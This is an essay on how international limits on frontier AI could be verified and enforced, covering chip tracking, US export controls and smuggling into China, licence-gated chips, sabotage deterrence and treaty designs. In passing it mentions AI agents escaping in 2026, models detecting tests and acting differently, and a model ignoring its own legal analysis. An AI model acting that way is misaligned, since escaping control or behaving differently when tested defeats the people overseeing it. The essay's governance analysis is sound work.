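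Ansari argues that the devices needn't be impossible to break into if tampering leaves visible traces, as it does with the IAEA's seals. Inspectors would then know that something was wrong, even if they couldn't tell what the chip had been doing.

Governments would also have to decide how much doubt they could accept about whether others were complying. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests, because instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the number of inspections each side wanted was based on political judgement rather than a technical finding. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. An AI treaty might similarly cover large declared data centres and leave out whatever the parties couldn't agree to inspect.

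### Is there an equivalent of uranium?

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" think the nuclear comparison is misleading. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that a nuclear weapon needs special materials, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces, whereas AI is mostly software with many ordinary uses. They would prefer a system closer to the one for approving new medicines, and an international scientific panel like the one on climate change.

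Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that states built up nuclear safeguards because they agreed that the threat was real. He saw no comparable agreement about how AI might cause a catastrophe. Governments have seen AI incidents since then, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but they still disagree about how serious the danger is. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), add that the nuclear comparison raises false hopes and distracts from practical rules for particular industries.

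The usual reply is that inspectors could track advanced chips as they track uranium. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the high-speed memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today. Chips may therefore be easier to control at the source than uranium, which many countries can mine.

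The reply is convincing about supply but weaker about what an inspector learns from finding the material. Uranium enriched to 90% is suspicious in a state that has declared no use for it, but 20,000 AI chips may be running a translation service, so inspectors who find them still have to establish what the chips computed. The concentration of suppliers could also fade, Ansari warns, in about the time it takes to develop the best monitoring hardware.

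Inspecting chips also doesn't resolve the objection in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). IAEA inspectors can measure uranium without being as skilled as the people who enriched it. The equivalent for AI would be to measure what a model can do, but tests can show that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one. If testers fail to get a model to design a weapon, someone more skilled might still succeed. The paper also cites research in which models recognised with up to 80% accuracy that they were being tested, so they might behave differently in a test than in use.

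A rule about the amount of training avoids this problem because inspectors can count operations, so they could enforce it fairly objectively. But the number of operations only roughly predicts danger, and governments would have to keep revising the rule.

### What inspection handles worst

The main reason for revising the limit is algorithmic progress, as developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years and 6,250 in four, which is below the size that satellites can reliably find. Faster chips would shrink the site further. Monitoring of declared chips would still work, because it covers each chip individually, but hidden sites would become steadily more useful to a state that cheats. Developers can also improve an existing model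 without another large training run, for example by training it on a stronger model's answers.

Copying is even harder to detect. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing material, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Shavit accepts that his system couldn't stop a forbidden model from spreading once someone had trained it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights of powerful models inside a few very secure data centres and monitoring those centres closely. But developers have already published the weights of many models, and inspectors can't recall them.

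Military secrecy limits how closely anyone can inspect a state's AI programme. A list of military data centres, for example, would tell an enemy what to bomb. Checks that use fingerprints of a model's memory and re-runs on trusted computers could protect secrets, as covers did for warheads under New START, but both sides would have to trust the equipment. China might suspect that an American chip with built-in monitoring also worked for American intelligence, and the United States would have similar doubts about a Chinese device on its military's network. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere, explores how far the two countries could cooperate on such checks.

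Inspectors would have the least success enforcing rules about how models are used. A training run uses thousands of chips for months, but a finished model can answer an army's question in seconds on far fewer. Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring use would require inspectors to know about every running copy of the model. Even then, the same model on the same chips could be used both to plan supply routes and to choose targets. If a treaty required human approval for every target, inspectors might have to read the army's own queries and orders to check compliance, which few armies would allow.

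## What could be done to a state that breaks the rules?

If inspectors reported that a government had trained a forbidden model, and most other governments believed them, those governments could respond in ways ranging from publishing the evidence to bombing the data centre. Most of the peaceful options would hurt a small state far more than the United States or China. The best evidence of how such measures affect a large state comes from American controls on the sale of AI chips to China, which have probably slowed Chinese developers but not stopped them.

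The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Response | Who can apply it | How soon it acts | Against a smaller state | Against the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone with evidence | Days | Sometimes works | Weak |
| Loss of shared benefits | Members of an agreement | Weeks to months | Strong if the state depends on others | Weak |
| Trade and financial sanctions | The Security Council or a group of large economies | Days to years | Often costly | Both can veto UN sanctions and retaliate against others |
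| Denial of chips and chip-making equipment | The few countries that supply them | Months to years | Strong | Partly works against China, hardly against the United States |
| Chips that need a renewed licence | Whoever issues the licences | Days to weeks | Strong once such chips are in use | Only if they had accepted such chips |
| Sabotage | States with skilled hackers and spies | Hours to months | Strong | Possible but dangerous |
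| Military force | States with strong armed forces | Hours to days | Strong | Could start a nuclear war |

### Publicity, lost benefits and sanctions

Publicity helped in eastern China, where emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical fell after scientists traced them. But China's leaders had little reason to protect those factories and would have much more reason to protect a military AI project. Publicity can also backfire, because a government's rivals may start racing if they learn it is close to a powerful model.

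An agreement could give its members benefits that they would lose if they broke the rules. The 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let countries keep using their AI chips as long as supervisors could check them. It also suggests offering members security and access to AI infrastructure. A country that rents its computing power from abroad could lose it within weeks. Losing these benefits would have little effect on the United States, because it would be supplying most of them.

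The UN Security Council can impose sanctions quickly, as it did in 1990 when it placed an embargo on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait, but it took more than four years to impose sanctions on Iran. The United States and China can each veto any UN sanctions against themselves, so other governments would have to act outside the Council and accept retaliation.

In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on certain restricted lists. China retaliated with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. According to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which American weapons makers depend. In November, after trade talks, the United States suspended the new rule for a year (Swanson 2025,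 *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The dispute also involved American tariffs. Few smaller states could have retaliated in this way.

### American chip controls on China

The United States first targeted individual companies, putting the Chinese technology company Huawei on a restricted list in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of all chips with certain advanced characteristics, and it tightened the limits a year later. The department's export control bureau, BIS, aimed to restrict China's ability to make advanced chips as well as buy them.

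BIS has had to keep revising the rules. It first limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, then switched in 2023 to limiting computing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* adds that BIS extended licensing to 43 countries to stop traders from shipping chips through third countries. It also brought its limits on chip-making machines closer to Japanese and Dutch ones. In December 2024 it added the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, more machines, and some goods made outside the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

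The United States imposed these controls with some help from allies, and no international body was involved. No treaty forbids China to develop advanced AI, and the United States never named a project that China could give up to have the controls lifted. The controls can therefore show how well denial works, but not whether a state would return to an agreement after being punished for a breach.

The controls seem to have widened the gap between American and Chinese hardware. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports the controls, says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. The gap between finished models is much smaller. Kyle Chan wrote in testimony to a House committee that the best Chinese models trail American ones by several months or more.

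Chan blames the Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute partly on the controls and partly on a lack of money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The two causes are hard to separate, and even the amount of compute China has is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims only to have the right order of magnitude, and concludes that opinions on whether the controls work rest on "hunches".

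### How China got chips anyway

Smugglers supplied much of what the controls were meant to withhold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The central estimate would fill 66 data centres of 10,000 H100s each, roughly the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.

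Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to reach about 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the likely number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handled, which gave about 700,000. The first figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that outsiders detect, which Epoch AI guessed was 10–80%, with a median of about 25%.

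If the chance of detection is one in four, deterring smuggling takes very large penalties. In the biggest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. Epoch AI says smuggled servers can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At the lower figure, the mark-up on $2.5 billion of servers would be $1.25 billion, so the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion to satisfy p × F > G. Prison adds to the deterrent, but only for people American prosecutors can reach, and selling these chips is legal inside China.

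Chinese companies could also rent the chips legally, even from data centres inside the United States. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 in Japan. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in South-East Asia.

The third way round the controls is to make chips at home. Beijing has pushed Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips and has sometimes turned down American ones. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then limited H20 imports. China may now buy the stronger H200 under licence but has ordered few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*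 (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought China's own chips were "probably many years behind".

Denying a state advanced chips becomes less effective as the state learns to do without them. It also doesn't affect the chips already in the country, which become more useful as training methods improve. A country that has no advanced chips and no way to make them is much more vulnerable to this measure.

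Other countries would find it very hard to deny the United States AI chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off supply, but both rely on the United States for their defence, and American data centres already hold most of the world's AI chips.

### The rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres

On 16 November 2026 BIS moved to restrict chip rentals. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre gives companies based in China or a few other countries, such as Russia and Iran, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. INF Tech rented seven times that amount and Tencent rented 45 times.

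The rule covers chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre starts renting them out above the limit, its owner needs American permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Owners can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. Suppliers must check who owns a data centre's customers. They also need licences for nearly all sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling.

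BIS may also punish governments that tolerate evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and tighter licensing among the possible penalties. These can work even if none of the five countries accepts the American view of China, because all five need the chips. The FATF grey list puts similar pressure on states, but in this case a single government writes the list.

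The rule took effect three days after its release. Owners of existing data centres have 90 days to work out whether they need permission, and BIS will decide case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). A national government can therefore act on chips about as quickly as Euratom acted on the fuel plant in Lingen. But these data centres had openly served Chinese customers for years before the rule. In a related case, Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China.

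The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling. Data centres inside the United States may still be a gap in export controls, because selling chips to a company there isn't an export. The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap, but only the House has passed it.

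China called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to protect its interests, according to *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (Xinhua, 2026). Yet on 24 November it extended its pause on curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. These materials are used in chips and military equipment. China makes 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, so it could have retaliated by letting the pause lapse. A broader trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

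Before the rule came out, Tan warned that Washington could cut off China's access to rented computing "only once". If it did so early, China would speed up its own chip production, and Washington would no longer have the threat when a more dangerous project appeared. An international body that enforced its rules by withholding chips would face the same problem, since it would have to leave potential violators dependent on foreign chips.

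### Chips that need permission to run

Chips could be built to stop working unless someone renews their permission. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) proposes that new AI chips should work only if they can securely prove their location, with no way to switch the check off. A time-limited licence would go further. An authority would send each chip a digital permit with an expiry date, signed with a secret key. The chip would verify the signature, and would shut down if no new permit arrived in time.

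Refusing to renew the permits that chips need to keep running would work faster than denying a state new chips, because it affects chips the state already has. If permits lasted 30 days, the state could finish at most about a quarter of a four-month training run before its chips stopped.

Permits would also allow a penalty to take effect when governments can't agree. Sanctions usually require a decision to punish, which a powerful state or its allies can block. A permit expires unless someone renews it, much as the old UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But a mistaken accusation or a breakdown at the authority could then shut down computers that hospitals depend on.

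Other countries would have to trust the authority a great deal. If American officials held the key, other countries would see the permits as another American export control. If the United States and China each held half of it, either could stop the other's chips, so neither country's armed forces would want to rely on them. A thief who stole the key could keep forbidden chips running. A violator could also turn to the millions of chips already in use, which lack the feature. According to the draft treaty, today's security features are too weak for remote monitoring, so chips would probably have to be monitored on site permanently or stay off until the technology improves.

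Stopping the chips would also leave a finished model intact. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a state could move a copy to ordinary, unmonitored machines and run it there.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on a treaty or a court. States can already disrupt each other's AI projects, for example by hacking data centres. A government that expects a rival to sabotage its bid for superintelligence has less reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist rather than calling for attacks, and they suggest ways to keep it stable.

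Sabotage could start in secret, move on to open cyberattacks and end, as a last resort, with physical attacks on data centres. The main attraction of this threat is that neither the United States nor China can veto it, so it could work against both. It should also slow both sides down, unlike a race.

The repeated-game model gives an idea of how reliable the threat of sabotage would have to be. Let w be the chance that a cheater gains lasting dominance if nobody interferes, and let s be the chance that sabotage stops it first. The cheater's chance of dominance is then (1 − s)w. With the large prize, restraint fails once that chance reaches about 10.5%, however patient the states are. Saboteurs would therefore have to stop at least 79% of cheaters' projects if w is 50%, and at least 47% if w is 20%.

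*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The threat of sabotage gives governments an obvious motive to protect their projects in this way, and doing so would weaken the deterrent.

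Because sabotage is secret, engineers whose training run fails may also not know whether someone attacked it, so their government may learn nothing from the attack. If they do find out, they may blame the wrong country. Since no agreement defines which projects deserve sabotage, a government could use the same methods to cripple a foreign company just for outcompeting a domestic one.

### Force as a last resort

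The draft treaty on artificial superintelligence (ASI) goes furthest, with Article XII allowing force as a last resort. Its overview uses milder language, calling on members to "disrupt ASI development if needed", in addition to sanctions and visa bans. Barnett, who helped write the draft, compares such force to the most extreme measures states have taken to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

The case for punishing a violator before a disaster depends on the size of the danger. Under the draft treaty's reasoning, even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. For someone who accepts that estimate, a treaty that can punish a violator only after a disaster makes little sense. A credible threat of punishment might also deter violations, so that nobody had to carry it out.

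Military force is quick, but the 2025 strikes on Iran also ended most inspections there. An attack on a data centre could have a worse result, because it would destroy the chips while copies of the model might survive elsewhere.

The most serious objection to attacking a country's data centres is that a nuclear-armed state might treat the attack as the start of a larger war, especially if its armed forces used those data centres. Other governments would probably hesitate to attack the United States or China whatever a treaty required, and both countries would know it. Barnett replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be willing to enforce the rules. That seems too quick, because a leader could accept limits at home that require little sacrifice and still refuse to risk nuclear war over a suspected violation.

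Suspicions can also be mistaken. Suppose one in a hundred large data centres hosts a forbidden project, and intelligence agencies correctly flag 90% of such sites but wrongly flag 2% of lawful ones. They would flag about three sites in every hundred, and each flagged site would have only a 31% chance of hosting a forbidden project. More evidence would improve the odds, but governments that feared a sudden breakthrough would feel pressure to act before they had time to gather it. The 2003 invasion of Iraq went ahead despite the inspectors' findings.

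Strong states could also abuse the power. The draft's initial Executive Council consists of the United States and China, and the draft acknowledges that this reflects their geopolitical weight. These two countries could use force against a smaller country's project while protecting their own, and neither is likely to approve an attack on itself. The UN Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence or with the permission of the Security Council, where both countries also have a veto.

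### How much changes while governments deliberate

A capability that doubles every four months doubles twelve times in four years, a 4,096-fold increase. AI has no single measure of capability, but the computing needed to reach a given level has been falling at a comparable speed. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, which means it halves about every two to eight months. Halving every four months, or a factor of 8 a year, is within that range, so twelve doublings in four years is plausible but far from certain.

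The table starts with a project that needs 10,000 chips and shows how many the same project would need later. Euratom took eleven weeks to respond in Lingen.

| Annual fall in computing needed | Chips needed after 11 weeks | Chips needed after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7,900 | 123 |
| 8-fold | 6,400 | 2 or 3 |
| 60-fold | 4,200 | Fewer than 1 |

No trend is sure to continue for four years, and the largest figures are hard to believe. But even at the slowest rate, a project that satellites could find at the start would fit into a shipping container or two by the time a process as slow as the one against Iran produced its first sanctions. If enforcement were as fast as Euratom's, the project would still be large enough to find and stop.

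Governments could save time by agreeing on the consequences in advance. If inspectors reported a forbidden run, suppliers could stop chip deliveries at once and permits could lapse, while a court heard the accused government's objections afterwards. The US government acted in much the same order with Anthropic in June 2026. But fast penalties make an inspector's mistake more harmful, so it makes sense to start with penalties that are easy to undo.

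### Is the window for restraint closing?

Barnett thinks that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, but he means the argument to appeal also to governments that only want to keep the option open. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; six as difficult to reverse; and four as reversible, including weak enforcement and states' refusal to accept inspection.

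Barnett's strongest premise is that nobody can reliably withdraw a dangerous model. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Even an honest government couldn't prove it had deleted them all. But Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a more harmful one. Someone could reasonably argue that current models already meet that definition, in which case it is already partly too late to act.

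The premise about chips is weaker. Barnett worries that chips are spreading to too many places to track, and the smuggling into China shows that governments can lose count of them. But Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up only about 3% of the world's total, and most computing power is still in large data centres. Governments could also regain some control as old chips wear out, since new ones are easier to track.

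The premise about algorithms is plausible, but the estimates vary too widely to say when the window would close. If the number of chips needed fell threefold each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need just one in a little over eight years. If it fell sixtyfold each year, that would take a little over two years. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should act early.

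Inspection may become easier with time. Chips that measure their own computing could be in wide use by 2032–2035, and a serious accident could make leaders more willing to accept inspection. Waiting for either would be risky, because if algorithms keep improving, small data centres might become dangerous just as inspectors get good tools for monitoring large ones.

Barnett describes the costs of his proposals today as relatively small. That is fair for registering chips and protecting whistleblowers, but he also wants to keep chip-making equipment away from countries unlikely to accept future inspection, and China is very unlikely to consider that cost small.

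He also wants governments to discourage direct sales of chips to small buyers and have them rent computing power instead, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres. The American rule of November 2026 does roughly the opposite for Chinese companies. It may deny them computing power for a while, but it also gives them a stronger reason to buy smuggled or Chinese chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to monitor than chips in a Malaysian data centre.

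## What forms could enforceable oversight of AI take?

Penalties can only take effect quickly if governments have already settled who inspects, who decides whether a state has broken the rules, and what happens next. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies, some of which would only assess the science or share out the technology's benefits. Five designs are more ambitious and would try to change what a state does with its own AI. Most of these could put real pressure on a medium-sized country, but all five would struggle to constrain a military project in the United States or China.

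### An inspectorate that enforces a training limit

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would create a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every country. Members would have to apply the rules to their own laboratories as well as to companies.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for any run above 10^22. Members could use no more than 10^23 operations to retrain a model that existed before the treaty. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, so the treaty would stop new frontier models, though existing ones could keep running. It would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because progress in either would soon make a limit on computing useless.

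A new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections. Before a run that needs approval, the developer would show the inspectors all its code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. Members would have 120 days to register their large groups of chips and would accept constant monitoring of the sites where they kept them. Military data centres could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreigners. People who reported violations could get asylum in another member state.

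If a member suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the order, up to 20 times a year.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would have to order any challenge inspection. Both would have to agree before the Council acted, and each could veto the technical body's decisions, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft takes the idea of challenge inspections, does not give a country this power. Negotiators could remove it by letting an inspection go ahead unless the whole Council agreed to stop it. The clause that restored UN sanctions on Iran reversed the vote in this way.

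A member state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order extra monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. The Council itself, rather than a court, would judge whether a violation had taken place.

The draft also includes measures meant to make leaving less useful. The Council could cap world production of AI chips to stop states from stockpiling them before withdrawing. Moving chip-making equipment between countries would require the Council's consent, and members normally could not sell AI chips to states outside the treaty. Losing that supply would hurt most countries much more than China or the United States.

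### Certification of whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would qualify if its laws and regulators met minimum standards for civilian AI. Governments would still have to negotiate those standards.

National regulators would inspect the companies, and the organisation would check the regulators. Governments with advanced laboratories might find this arrangement easier to accept than foreign inspectors, who could steal designs. The organisation could also inspect companies directly in countries that lacked experts and asked for help. Its board would include technical experts, civil society groups, and states with and without frontier developers.

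A country that failed to meet the organisation's standards would lose its certificate. Other countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve its AI, and could also refuse to sell it chips. Each importing country would write the bans into its own law, and the organisation could make this a condition of certification. If Brazil kept buying AI products from an uncertified country, for example, it would risk its own certificate. Sanctions usually fail when too few states join in, but Trager and colleagues point out that under this system states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

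A state could leave the scheme at any time, but it would lose the same trade as a state that had failed certification. The aviation and finance regimes the proposal draws on are hard to leave for the same reason. AI would be harder to police at a border, though, because officials can see where an airliner is registered but can't tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a car part.

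The proposal leaves out AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to appear first in private companies, and thought civilian rules could serve as a trial for military ones. That was a reasonable starting point in 2023, but the exclusion means a government could remove its most dangerous work from oversight by moving it from a company into a ministry.

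### A US–China agreement that others join later

An agreement could start with the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers. According to the draft treaty, if only the United States halted, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only those two countries halted, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. An agreement between them would therefore give them time to bring in other countries.

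Parts of the draft treaty and of the old American–Soviet arms agreements suggest how an agreement between two countries might work. Each country would keep its own training runs, civilian and military, below the limit and allow resident inspectors from the other. Each would also monitor the other with its own intelligence services, as the draft expects the two to do even inside a larger coalition. A joint committee would discuss complaints, but with two members and no judge, it could settle a complaint only if both countries wanted to. If one country cheated and refused to stop, the other would stop complying too. Either could leave after a notice period, which was six months under START and three under New START (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

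Trager and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could begin with a small group of states and then expand. They add that the possibility of a small agreement may help bring about a larger one, presumably because states don't want others to write the rules without them.

Countries that joined later would face rules written by two rivals, the United States and China. They would probably want the right to inspect the founders as well as submit to inspection themselves. Without that right, they would have to trust the founders not to overlook each other's violations while punishing everyone else's.

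### One joint project

Governments could instead replace their national projects with one they run together. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) describes a similar plan for nuclear energy. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international organisation with exclusive control of atomic power, from the raw materials to the power plants. The Soviet Union distrusted Western motives and rejected the plan. Seven years later President Eisenhower proposed nearly the opposite, spreading civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to build bombs. The IAEA grew out of that idea.

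In the AI version Finke considers, the limits would still apply to everyone except the joint project. Its members could set its pace and its safety spending without worrying that a competitor would overtake them. Scientists from each member state would presumably see the work for themselves. Inspectors would still have to look for secret national projects, which is the hardest part of inspection.

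A governing board of member states would make the decisions, perhaps with fixed voting shares like those that Forethought suggests for a coalition of democracies. If a member trained its own model in secret, the others could shut it out of the project's models and computers. But that member's scientists would keep what they had learned, and if the main data centre stood on its territory, the member could seize the building. Spreading the chips among several countries could reduce the risk of seizure.

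Finke doubts that many governments would want to create such a project, because it would need cooperation that may be unprecedented and could become powerful compared with any single member. Bargaining would also be a problem, because if the limits could end only once a particular country had joined, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

### Rules inside national law and AI systems

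A treaty can also constrain the people and machines a state would need to break it. States can bind people through ordinary domestic law. The United States passed an act in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to its companies, and it amended the Clean Air Act after joining the Montreal Protocol. The draft treaty would similarly require each member to have an agency that punishes forbidden AI research.

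Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose AI agents that obey their users except when an instruction would breach a chosen treaty. Before acting, an agent would spend some computing time considering whether its plan was legal, and would refuse if it decided it was not. The proposal builds on "law-following AI", which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe as plausibly desirable. States could accept such agents more easily than intrusive monitoring, and would have less reason to fear that a rival's agents were looking for loopholes.

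The design would bind any state that agreed to use only AI agents that check their own plans against a treaty and refuse to carry out any it forbids. National courts could hear disputes afterwards. A government could leave the arrangement by switching to another model, perhaps secretly, so outsiders would still need a way to confirm which model it was running.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical weakness in the proposal, which assumes that an AI system can reflect on a legal question and act on its conclusion. A model could write a sound legal analysis and then ignore it. Treaties can also be ambiguous, as the ABM Treaty was, and a model trained by one government might favour that government's reading.

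AI agents whose orders can't be reversed could also be dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could make a state's promises more credible, but warns that they could also enable extortion and prevent states from backing down in a crisis. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly expect that very capable AI might help states bind themselves, whether to cooperate or to coerce others. A government could, for instance, order its agents to retaliate automatically and then be unable to call them off.

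### A military run above the limit

Suppose each agreement uses the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. The army of a major power starts a run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit, on 20,000 H100 chips at a declared military data centre. At full speed, the run would pass the limit after about 14 hours, be 12% complete after a week and about half complete after a month, and finish on day 58. A real run might take twice as long. Another government receives good evidence of the run on the third day.

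| Design | First week | First month | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty inspectorate | The accused state has to acknowledge the complaint | The Council can order inspections and a halt, unless the accused has a veto | Sanctions and loss of chip supplies, with the same exception |
| Certification | Nothing, because military AI is outside the system | Nothing, unless a company is doing the work | Possible trade bans if a company was involved |
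| US–China agreement | The other side protests and asks for access | It starts a run of its own if the first continues | A race, or a new agreement |
| Joint project | Other members shut the violator out | The project can train a competing model | The violator has its own model, and the project may be ahead |
| National law and treaty-following AI | AI agents refuse to help, and staff may report the run | The army replaces the agents or works without them | Prosecutions, if courts are independent and learn of the run |

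Under the draft treaty, the response would depend heavily on which country's army was carrying out the run. If it were Russia's, Russia would have until day 8 to explain. The Council could then send inspectors, who might arrive on about day 10, when the run would be 17% complete. It could also order Russia to switch off the chips or hand them over. If Russia refused, the Council could stop the run only by disabling the chips remotely, which the draft allows but nobody can yet do reliably.

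If the army were American or Chinese, its government could veto the inspection and every penalty. The other government would have to respond alone, so the treaty would work much like a bilateral agreement when enforced against its two leading members.

A bilateral agreement could deter this violation quite well, because evidence of it appears early. A rival with equally good chips that started its own run on day 10 would finish about ten days after the violator, so cheating would bring only a short lead. But if the run stayed secret until it finished, the lead would be about two months, and longer if the rival had let its data centres fall out of use. If even a short lead had a reasonable chance of bringing lasting dominance, a threat to catch up would deter very little.

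The joint project could respond fastest if it had far more computing power. With 200,000 H100 chips, it could complete a training run of the same size in under six days. The violator would gain little from its secret model, but the other members would then be racing, which the project was meant to prevent.

Certification would probably be too slow even if governments extended it to military programmes. Auditors would have to review the country, the board would have to withdraw its certificate, and importers would have to apply the bans, all within 58 days. The threat of import bans might still deter a government that was planning years of military work and wanted to keep its export markets.

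Treaty-following agents are the only part of the five designs that could stop the run before it began. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering, so an agent's refusal would at least be inconvenient. It might also alert an engineer who hadn't known that the run was illegal. However, an army determined to continue could use an older model that doesn't follow the treaty.

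### Scores on the six powers

These ratings are rough judgements that assume each design works as proposed. "Others" means states not on the draft treaty's Executive Council.

| | Binds without consent | Compels information and entry | Stops an activity | Penalty larger than the gain | Independent decision | Prevents exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty inspectorate | Others, after joining | Others | Others, if chips can be disabled | Others, probably | No | Partly |
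| Certification (civilian AI) | In effect | Through national regulators | Through national regulators | For many economies | Partly | In effect |
| US–China agreement | No | While both consent | No | Only if a lead brings little | No | No |
| Joint project | No | Inside the project | Inside the project | Possibly | No | No |
| National law and treaty-following AI | No | Through national courts | Only if the army can't replace the agents | No | Where courts are independent | No |

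No design reliably stops an American or Chinese military project. The weaker entries differ in useful ways, though, and several were hard to judge.

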